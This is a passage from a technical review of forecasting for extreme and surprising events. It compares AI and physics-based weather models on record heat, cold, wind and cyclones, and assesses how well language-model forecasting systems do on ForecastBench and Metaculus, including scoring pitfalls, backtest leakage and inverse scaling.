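Not all of the 244,450 cells have a thermometer, so researchers compare forecasts with an estimate of the actual weather. Following standard practice, Zhang and colleagues compared most of the networks with ERA5 and compared HRES with ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate HRES starts from. *Beyond the record* compares every model with both. The table gives the typical error of two-day forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid, always for the same set of ERA5 records. Errors are root mean squares, in degrees for temperature and metres per second for wind.

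| Records and source of the truth | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat, operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold, ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold, operational analysis | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind, ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind, operational analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

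For heat and cold, HRES ranks last when forecasts are scored against ERA5 and first when they are scored against the operational analysis. For wind, it ranks first in both cases.

GraphCast is usually scored against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis, which gives HRES a further advantage if ERA5 is also used to select the records. Because these cases were selected for their extreme ERA5 values, those values are extreme partly by chance, and the operational analysis tends to be milder for the same cases. Scored this way, GraphCast has an error of 1.42 degrees on heat records and HRES has an error of 0.87. If the operational analysis is also used to select the records for HRES, its error rises to 1.16 degrees. This cuts its lead over GraphCast by about half, though the two models are then tested on partly different events.

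Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had trained further on the operational analysis from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year. HRES still had smaller errors when they used that analysis both to identify the records and to measure the errors. This suggests that the mismatch in reference data was not the only reason for HRES's lead. But this version of GraphCast also gives single forecasts, so its forecasts are still pulled toward the average.

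### A score that counts false alarms

A fairer test would focus on extremes without selecting cases by their outcome. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by applying the CRPS only above a threshold u, such as the previous record:

twCRPS = ∫ from u to ∞ of (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

The symbols mean the same as in the ordinary CRPS. The threshold comes from past data, so the score includes every case, whether or not a record occurs. A forecast scores worse if it gives too little probability to a record that happens or any probability to one that doesn't.

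Suppose the record high at some location is 40 °C. On ten days that look identical in advance, the temperature reaches 42 °C on one and 37 °C on the other nine.

| Forecast for each day | CRPS on the record day | Average twCRPS over ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 42 °C, 90% chance of 37 °C | 4.05 | 0.18 |
| Certainly 42 °C | 0 | 1.80 |
| Certainly 37 °C | 5 | 0.20 |

The constant alarm looks perfect when judged only on the record day. Over all ten days, its threshold-weighted score is ten times as bad as that of the correct probabilities. But the threshold-weighted score, like the Brier score, barely distinguishes the correct probabilities from a forecast that rules out the record, so a comparison needs many cases.

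A single forecast of the mean gives no probability of a record, and scoring it with the threshold-weighted CRPS doesn't supply one. Before scoring, researchers can convert the forecast into probabilities by looking at what happened when the model made similar forecasts. If a network's forecasts of 38 °C preceded temperatures above 40 °C one time in ten, a new forecast of 38 °C would mean a 10% chance of exceeding 40 °C. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied this recalibration to HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. *Beyond the record* cautions that the recalibration used the same data as the test, so a forecaster might not achieve these gains on future records.

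*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the models contain similar amounts of information, and that their rankings differ between scores mainly because the models are miscalibrated in different ways, which each score penalises differently. HRES predicts records much more often than the networks do, so it tends to score better when only extreme outcomes are counted and worse when false alarms are heavily penalised. The two papers disagree about whether the networks contain more information than HRES, but neither supports the view that HRES has much more information about extremes.

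### Learned ensembles against the physics-based ensemble

Newer networks produce their own ensembles. Some, such as Google's GenCast, generate each possible future by gradually turning random noise into a realistic weather pattern. Others, such as WeatherNext 2, are trained to minimise the CRPS, which rewards a realistic spread. These systems can assign a 10% chance to a record even if their average forecast is well below it.

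*Beyond the record* compares four learned ensembles with the ECMWF ensemble over land in 2022, using ERA5 both to define the records and to check the forecasts. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 18–34% better than the ECMWF ensemble's for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. Ten days ahead, their advantage narrowed to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

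Wind was harder to forecast. Two days ahead, three of the systems were 16% to 19% better than the ECMWF ensemble, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. When the threshold was two standard deviations beyond the record, two of the three better systems also fell slightly behind the ECMWF ensemble at ten days. The standard deviation here measures how much each location's monthly extremes vary between years. Of the learned ensembles, only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every threshold and lead time up to that point.

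For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage grew as the record was exceeded by a wider margin. At two standard deviations beyond the record, their two-day scores were 55% to 62% better than the ECMWF ensemble's. This appears to contradict what Zhang and colleagues found, but only 28 cases in the year were that extreme, and neighbouring cells probably shared some of the same heatwaves. The ECMWF ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so much of the difference came from its false alarms. On the 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the ECMWF ensemble's.

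That last comparison selects cases by their outcome, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to it, and avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events. But doing better mainly on days when no record is broken does not show that a system would give more warning of a disaster. The evidence is stronger for cold, where WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted error at the same depth, on the extremes that occurred, was about half that of the ECMWF ensemble.

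Wessel and colleagues studied only heat but used a finer grid. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, and scored the forecasts against the operational analysis. For record heat three days ahead, their Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the ECMWF ensemble's. Weather services usually correct an ensemble's forecasts using statistics on its past errors, but a simple correction of this kind improved the ensemble's score by only 14%. The learned systems' advantage again shrank with lead time, from about 30% at 12 hours to between 14% and 18% at five days for the hottest 1% of conditions.

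Depending on the lead time, between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than all 50 members of the ECMWF ensemble. For the two learned systems, the range was 9% to 21%. A high miss rate doesn't necessarily mean that an ensemble is poor, because this measure looks only at records. In the example with signal and noise, even a perfect ensemble of 50 members would miss about 39% of the outcomes at 4. The measure also favours ensembles that predict records too often. The statistically corrected ECMWF ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of the records, but the probability it gave to records was about 40% higher than their frequency justified. The learned systems' results are more impressive because they missed few records and also gave records about the right probability overall.

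The dataset used as the truth also affects how ensembles compare. ERA5 and the operational analysis agreed on only 317,268 heat records in 2022, about half of ERA5's 622,799 and 40% of the operational analysis's 795,818. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the ECMWF ensemble had a better Brier score for records than the learned systems at three days, but a worse one at three and a half. By contrast, an earlier version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the ECMWF ensemble in 2020 when ERA5 was the truth, and came last when the operational analysis was.

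To break the tie, they scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10% better than the ECMWF ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half, and WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. The test isn't fully independent, because both analyses draw on these measurements. But neither network trained on them directly, so this is the best evidence so far that the advantage on record heat is real.

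### Tropical cyclones

Cyclones are a harder test than temperature because the most dangerous winds cover a small area. Zhang and colleagues cite evaluations in which earlier networks predicted cyclone paths better than HRES but had larger errors in cyclone strength than physics-based forecasts. This pattern fits the tendency of learned forecasts to be pulled toward the average, since smoothing weakens the centre of a storm more than it moves it.

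Ensembles seem to have reduced the problem. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated GenCast, FGN (the model underlying WeatherNext 2) and FourCastNet 3 on 178 tropical cyclones. The two systems in operational form improved on the ECMWF ensemble's CRPS by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, a network that also learned from a database of historical cyclones, forecast the path, strength and size of cyclones from 2023 to 2025 as accurately as leading operational models did a day or more later.

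WeatherNext Cyclones can also produce ensembles of up to 1,000 members. If a storm has a 0.5% chance of becoming extreme, a 50-member ensemble has only a 22% chance of including that outcome, while a 1,000-member ensemble will almost certainly include it several times. The larger ensemble helps only if the network can generate the extreme case. Neither cyclone evaluation removed strong cyclones from the training data, so they don't contradict the experiment with FourCastNet.

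### Local records and global ones

Most of the records in these studies are local. In Zhang and colleagues' data, about 1 in 1,100 land readings in 2020 was a heat record for its cell and month. A temperature that is unprecedented in one valley may be ordinary in the next, and a network trained on global data learns from both places. The proposed soft cap would have to be local, but the Dubai forecasts went far above the local maximum.

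The ensemble studies are therefore strong evidence against the claim that learned models generally fail once the weather passes a local record, at least for heat and cold. They also show that a single forecast of the mean is a poor basis for warnings. According to a press release from Zhang's university, KIT (2026), Sebastian Engelke, a co-author of Zhang and colleagues' study, thinks physics-based models remain indispensable for the most extreme events. This view is easier to defend for wind than for record heat. The ensemble results for heat count against it, though the learned systems still need a physics-based estimate of the starting conditions.

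None of these comparisons tests weather more extreme than any similar event in the global training data. Sun and colleagues call such an event a global gray swan, and the cyclone experiment comes closest to testing one. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation, and recommend more experiments that remove extremes from the training data. Training a modern ensemble without strong cyclones and scoring it with the threshold-weighted CRPS would address both sides' objections. Zhang's group is already testing probabilistic models, according to Physics World.

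### Adding simulated extremes to the training data

If missing examples are the problem, physics-based models can supply them. Zhang and colleagues propose training networks on simulations of different climates and of record-breaking events. They note that FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones much better when its training data included such cyclones. Those examples came from the historical record, though, so the result doesn't show that simulated ones are good enough.

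Long simulations produce few extremes, so researchers look for more efficient ways to generate them. Hakim and Agrawal, who turned Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Sandy, found similar storms starting from four other Atlantic hurricanes and suggest using them as training data. Rare-event sampling runs a physics-based model many times, stops the runs that seem headed for ordinary weather and makes slightly altered copies of the others. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines this method with a learned model. Sun and colleagues suggest a loop in which a neural network speeds up the search for extremes and then trains on the physics-based model's output.

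Some hybrid models keep the physical equations and use a neural network only for processes that the equations represent crudely. Others train a network under the constraint that its forecasts obey certain physical laws. In both cases, part of the forecast does not depend on similar weather appearing in the training data, but a hybrid can still fail outside the record if its learned part does.

Simulated extremes can also distort a network's probabilities. Suppose 1 in 10,000 storms becomes extreme, but developers add enough simulated cases to raise the share in the training data to 1 in 100. If they chose those cases because they became extreme, the network learns odds that are about 100 times too high. It would then predict a chance of about 50% for a storm whose true chance of becoming extreme is 1%. This change in how often extremes occur is called label shift, and developers can correct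 for it by giving the simulated storms less weight. To choose the weight, they need to know how rare such storms really are, which they may have to estimate with physics-based simulations like those Lin and Emanuel used for the Persian Gulf.

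## How well do language models forecast events now, and do the tests include surprises?

Language models can forecast events that lack a long numerical record, such as whether a government will fall or a company will go public. By late 2026, the best systems built on them were about as accurate as top human forecasters on the questions used in public tests. But many of those questions have unsurprising answers, and the usual scoring methods give very little weight to the surprising ones.

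### From a question to a probability

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs 65 simple bots that mostly work the same way but use different language models. To forecast whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026, for example, a bot searches the internet and gives a language model a summary of the news. Following a prompt of about 30 lines, the model writes down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes", and then a probability. The bot repeats this five times and combines the probabilities.

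Taking the median of several runs, as the COVID-19 hub did with its models, limits the effect of one stray answer. But the median would also discard that answer if it came from an important report that the other runs missed.

The best systems are more elaborate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes Cassi AI's system, which first generates sub-questions and search queries. For the OpenAI listing, these might include whether the company has hired banks and how long other companies took to file. The system then removes old or irrelevant search results and has several models make forecasts. Another language model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability, which can in principle follow a single outlying forecast if the reasoning behind it is good.

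These systems can also read far more than a person. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. A year earlier, the forecaster had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks hard-to-quantify judgment matters less than he had believed.

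### Level with the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute asks 500 yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks in a test called ForecastBench. The institute generates half of them from databases. These "dataset questions" include whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average. The other half are "market questions" from websites where people bet on events or forecast them. One was whether the United States would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

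*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) compares language models with superforecasters, people selected for a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.131. Extending this trend, the paper estimates that models will match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

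In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. It tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and got one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject the hypothesis, but this doesn't establish that the accuracies are equal, because the data may be just as compatible with a modest gap. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

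On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants had spent about four months forecasting outcomes such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times reports that AIs came first, second and fifth, and that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The scoring also rewarded forecasts that were close to the truth for a long time, which suits a bot that can check the news around the clock.

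Metaculus runs a stricter comparison with its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track records. Ten Pros discuss the questions with each other, and the bots can't see their forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b/p)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability that the Pros gave it. Zero means that the teams did equally well. The last column converts the average score back into a ratio.

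| Season | Bot team's average score | Typical ratio b/p |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 0.89 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 0.91 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 0.84 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 0.82 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.99 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 1.00 |

Wilson (2026) reports the summer results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* and gives a p-value of 0.935 for the difference. This implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either team could be somewhat better. Four individual Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A larger bot team did worse, as the ten best bots together scored −0.26 and all 274 together scored −12.08.

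### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, disputes the claim that AI systems match superforecasters on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, worked largely alone and made few updates. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and research has found that teams do better than individuals. The AI systems, meanwhile, have improved every few months.

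The two groups also answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on their 57 settled market questions, while Cassi AI's system beat it by 0.022 on its own market questions. The AI therefore ranks above the superforecasters on market questions. The 95% intervals run from 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters and from 0.006 to 0.040 for the AI. The comparison also assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026, which nobody has established.

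A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* raised the opposite objection, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. The objection was fair for GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi AI's system, which combines several models.

The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it promised a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. No results from that round appear to have been published by early December. For now, the Metaculus comparison better addresses Good Judgment's objection, because the Pros make current forecasts and can work together. It also supports a similar conclusion, since the bots scored slightly below the Pros but the difference was not significant.

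### Copying the market

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and typically differed from them by half a percentage point. Copying the price is a shortcut, like the network's use of location to tell stars from moons. It works well on the test, but a good score earned this way is weak evidence of how the model would do on a question with no market.

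Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price unchanged. ForecastBench's index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so always answering 50% scores 50. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.93, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they scored lower than copying it would have.

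In a second test of 527 entries, Dominus found that 442 were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better, after correcting for the number of tests. This test uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which reflects ten more days of news than the price the entrants were shown, so the first comparison is fairer to them. The article wrongly describes the second test as a comparison with the price they were shown. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters did best against the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. The correction may be too harsh on these two, because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests.

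A forecaster who copies the market also copies its mistakes about surprises. Good Judgment gives an example from 2023. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, futures markets swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates, but the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on later interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and referred to market prices in its written explanations. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the first example doesn't test an AI.

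A model that forecasts less accurately than the market can still add information to the market's forecast. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) had four language models forecast 4,974 settled questions without showing them any existing forecast. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical models. Yet combining the models' answers with the existing forecasts improved those forecasts' score by 3.35%, because some of the models' answers differed from them in the direction of the actual outcome. The gain was larger where few people had traded or forecast, and it fell by about half when the models were shown the existing forecast first. ForecastBench shows models the market price, so it may suppress some of the information they could add.

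Some developers have also made money by betting against markets, which they couldn't do by copying market prices. According to Hindustan Times, the company FutureSearch gained 6% on $100,000 on the betting site Kalshi between June and September 2026, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but it is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general because, with so many people trading, someone would have had a very high return by luck.

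### How answers leak into backtests

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments ask about events that haven't happened yet, so researchers have to wait for the answers. Many therefore use backtests, in which a model gets only information from before a past date and forecasts events whose outcomes are now known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak to the model.

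A backtest includes only questions that have already been settled, which can give some answers away. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher could include the question in a 2025 backtest because she died in 2022, making the answer "no". A "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a model with access to the test date can work out the answer without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset concerned events settled before their deadline, and that at least 10% of those in another became trivial once a forecaster knew they had been settled by the time of the test.

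Search engines leak information too. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Wuhan is a very large city, and a forecaster in 2018 would have had no particular reason to read about that institute. The search engine ranked old pages using what people came to care about later. This kind of leak is probably worst for the most surprising events, because they most change which old pages look important.

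It is hard to measure how well language models forecast surprises with either a live test or a backtest. A live test includes only the surprises that happen while it is running. A backtest could include the pandemic and every financial crisis on record, but those are the events a language model is most likely to have read about.

### Why surprises barely affect the score

Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions and gives a probability of 1% to ten events that then happen. Each of those ten forecasts has a Brier score of (0.01 − 1)² = 0.98, so together they add 9.8 to the total. Predicting all ten with certainty would therefore improve the average score by about 0.01, which is about half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

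A good forecaster could still have ten such surprises. If it gave 1% to all 1,000 events, about ten of them should happen. But if it gave 1% to only 200 events and ten of those happened, the right probability for the group was 5%, and the forecaster understated the risk by a factor of five. This raises the average Brier score on the 200 questions by (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016, and the average over all 1,000 by 0.0003. That is about one-sixtieth of the October gap, so a system could be dangerously overconfident about rare events with little effect on its leaderboard score.

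Metaculus's logarithmic score penalizes this mistake more. Over the same 1,000 questions, the mistake would lower a forecaster's score by about 0.8 points per question, three times the Pros' lead in summer 2026. But the Pros and bots had only 99 questions in common in the spring. If a surprise had happened that one team gave a 5% chance and the other 1%, their scores on that question would have differed by 161 points, or 1.6 points per question on average. The spring gap was 1.25 points per question, so a single event could have reversed the result. The tournament is therefore too small to show who handles surprises better.

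The published results from ForecastBench and Metaculus don't separate surprising outcomes from expected ones. Metaculus does separate results by question type, and in spring 2026 the bot team scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions (there were only nine) and +3.5 on numerical ones. Two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the bots' tournament ended in "no". The prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly, which is good advice except when the world changes abruptly.

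Scoring only the questions with surprising answers would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, because it would reward anyone who always predicts an upset. A better test would pick questions by their market price in advance, such as all those below 5%, and check how many of the events happened. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so it has many suitable questions. But the entrants saw those prices, so the results would partly measure how well the market handles rare events.

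Yes-or-no questions also don't measure the size of a surprise. One ForecastBench question asked whether expected inflation in the United States would be higher in a year. A forecaster who said 60% would get the same score whether it rose by 0.1 percentage points or by 5. If the forecaster had to name a level that expected inflation would stay below with 99% probability, the larger rise would expose a level that was too low. The institute planned to add such quantile questions in fall 2026, but it doesn't seem to have published any results from them by early December.

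Somebody also has to think of an event before it can become a market question. Dataset questions partly avoid this problem, because a bank failure that nobody asked about could still affect the next figures on inflation or share prices.

The tests provide even less evidence about how well models forecast events that are years away. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an advantage on such events, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously.

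### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress has repeatedly surprised forecasters. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, about long-term risks and about events that would be settled by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters gave a low probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did that July. Both groups also overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology.

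The problem seems to have continued. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven famous math problems.

A forecaster could easily reach a figure like 5% from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. No AI solved a Millennium Problem in the 26 years from 2000 to 2025. A standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened adds one success and one failure to the record, which gives 1/28, or 3.6%. But in most of those years no AI could do research mathematics, so the record comes from conditions that no longer exist.

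Astral Codex Ten counts the 5% forecast as a failure, which may be premature. The blog appears to be referring to OpenAI's September 2026 claim about the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is unclear whether independent mathematicians have verified the proof. The problem officially remains open, because the Clay Mathematics Institute awards its prize only after a solution has been published and withstood about two years of scrutiny. Even if the proof is correct, it is only one event, and one in twenty events with a probability of 5% should happen.

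Some of the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted extend this argument to the whole record. They argue that AI milestones are correlated, so many failed forecasts may reflect a single error. Suppose forecasters give 5% to each of ten milestones. If the milestones are independent, the chance that five or more happen is about 1 in 16,000. If they all depend on the same advance in training methods, and that advance has a 5% chance, then all ten happen 5% of the time, and ten bad forecasts are no stronger evidence against the forecasters than one.

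This is a good reply for forecasts made at the same time, such as those from 2022. It is less convincing for a series of new forecasts, because by 2026 forecasters had seen the earlier errors and could have corrected for them. If each year's forecasts were equally likely to be too low or too high, the chance of five straight years of underestimates would be 1 in 32. But that calculation assumes the errors are independent, and they aren't when forecasts cover overlapping years. People who collect failed forecasts may also overlook the milestones that arrived late. A proper test would fix a list of one-year questions in advance and count the errors in both directions.

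Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't solve the problem, because the system raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what rapid progress would imply for each question. Such a request requires conditional forecasting, a skill at which language models did significantly worse when the institute tested it about a year earlier.

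Forecasters are nevertheless using AI to estimate the chance of unprecedented disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Nobody can wait to see whether such forecasts are calibrated, so the project also asks about smaller losses, such as a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Harford suggests we may learn something about the larger risks from these smaller ones. That works only if small and large disasters have similar causes. If most small losses come from ordinary software failures and a disaster would require an AI that can resist human control, a forecaster could predict the small losses well for years without learning much about the disaster.

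## Do more capable language models forecast worse when a growing trend breaks?

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked language models to forecast quantities and found that more capable models did worse on series that grow faster than a straight line and may then collapse, such as epidemics and housing bubbles. When the researchers turned the same forecasts into answers to yes-or-no questions, the more capable models did better.

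Researchers call it inverse scaling when larger or more capable models do worse at a task. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) collected 11 examples through a prize contest and suggested several causes, such as a tendency to repeat memorised text instead of following instructions. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that performance on many of these tasks recovered in even larger models. A decline across one range of models may therefore not continue in later ones.

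### A game with known futures

The main experiment uses *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which is built on the open-source strategy game Freeciv. Computer-run civilizations build cities, develop technologies, collect money and fight. A language model reads about 350 lines of tables and events from the first 60 turns and forecasts, for example, how much money a civilization will have 30 to 210 turns later. The researchers then continue the game to get the answer. The games are new, so no model can have read about them. Models almost always answered correctly when asked about numbers already in the report, so misreading the report can't explain much of their forecasting error.

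For each question, the model gives five quantiles, at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Merrill and colleagues scored these with the CRPS and compared 28 models' average CRPS with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 114 on the index, to Claude Opus 4.6, at 155. The rank correlation between capability and forecasting accuracy would be +1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

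The correlation was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The reversal came from quantities that can fall. Treasuries ended more than 40% below their peak in 91% of cases, while territory, population and the number of cities shrank in 35% to 48%. At 210 turns, the correlations for these four quantities ranged from −0.10 for cities to −0.46 for treasuries. They were positive for the number of technologies (+0.22), which can't fall in the game, and for a civilization's overall score (+0.12).

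This result depends heavily on treasuries. Of the six correlations, only the one for treasuries was significant by itself. Without treasuries, the correlation for the other three quantities that can fall was −0.26, which was not significant. Lee and colleagues also list only 11 games for these questions, so the 55 cases for each quantity are probably five civilizations per game, and one war can affect several of them. The 95% interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of models, but not from the choice of games.

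Capability also leaves much of the difference between models unexplained. Lee and colleagues compared nine models over all horizons. OpenAI's o3 had the best average CRPS, 0.283, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst, 0.590, although both score 147 on the capabilities index.

### Why the two scores disagree

The cost of a single quantile is its pinball loss. If a forecaster states q as the quantile at level τ and the outcome is y, the loss is

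τ × (y − q) if y is at least q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

For a forecast of the 90th percentile, the pinball loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. The expected loss is lowest if the outcome exceeds the forecast one time in ten. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels, as the formula in *ProbRes* (2026) shows.

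Suppose weekly cases of a disease have been growing fast and then crash to 500. A forecast that put the 90th percentile at 50,000 gets a penalty of 0.1 × (50,000 − 500) = 4,950, while one that put it at 5,000 gets a penalty of 450. The table also includes the other four quantiles and a yes-or-no question about whether there will be more than 1,000 cases.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
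| 10th percentile | 100 | 300 |
| 25th percentile | 200 | 600 |
| 50th percentile | 400 | 1,000 |
| 75th percentile | 900 | 2,500 |
| 90th percentile | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Total pinball loss | 5,215 | 1,295 |
| Stated chance of more than 1,000 cases | 25% | 50% |
| Brier score on that question | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Forecaster A has four times the pinball loss but a much better Brier score. If A had put the 90th percentile at 50 million, the Brier score would still be 0.06, while the pinball loss would be about 5 million.

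A's forecast implies a probability of about 19% that there will be more than 20,000 cases, which gets a small Brier score of 0.04. But the CRPS adds up the Brier scores at every threshold, and A's score is similar at each of the 49,100 thresholds from 900 to 50,000. Together these add about 1,600 to the CRPS. B's corresponding range, from 2,500 to 5,000, adds about 80.

Merrill and colleagues found this disagreement in the models' actual forecasts. For the four quantities that can fall, they used each forecast's five quantiles to calculate the probability it gave to an outcome above the typical one. Capability correlated at +0.50 with accuracy measured by the Brier scores of these probabilities, and at −0.51 with accuracy measured by the CRPS.

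The paper also tests whether the reversal depends on the threshold, using forecasts of measles outbreaks 16 weeks ahead and thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. More capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold tested, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55, but worse CRPS, with a correlation of −0.40. The paper concludes that the choice of threshold doesn't explain the reversal. However, the CRPS is the sum of Brier scores across all thresholds, so if more capable models did better throughout the tested range, their worse CRPS must have come almost entirely from thresholds above the 90th percentile, which few outbreaks reached. The paper recommends using either the CRPS or Brier scores at a range of high thresholds, but the Brier scores would catch this failure only if some thresholds were far above normal outcomes.

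The losses arise in the upper quantiles. For the Freeciv quantities that can fall, the correlation for the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210, while the correlation for the 10th percentile stayed fairly flat. More capable models stated wider ranges, so they weren't simply more certain. Their upper quantiles rose with the growth while their 10th percentiles stayed where they were.

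But these higher upper quantiles were also better calibrated. At 210 turns, only 61% of outcomes were below the models' 90th percentiles on average, and this share tended to be closer to 90% for more capable models. A well-calibrated 90th percentile can still worsen a model's CRPS, because calibration doesn't measure how far the percentile is above the outcome. If a model raises many low estimates a little and a few high ones enormously, its calibration improves but its CRPS gets worse.

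### Curved growth and straight lines

A strategy game is too complex to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues generated 50 synthetic epidemics with a standard model of infection and recovery. The language models received 60 days of case numbers, with no description of what they measured, and forecast up to 210 further days. Between day 70 and day 149, an intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. In a control experiment where the series rose in a straight line before dropping, the correlation was +0.61.

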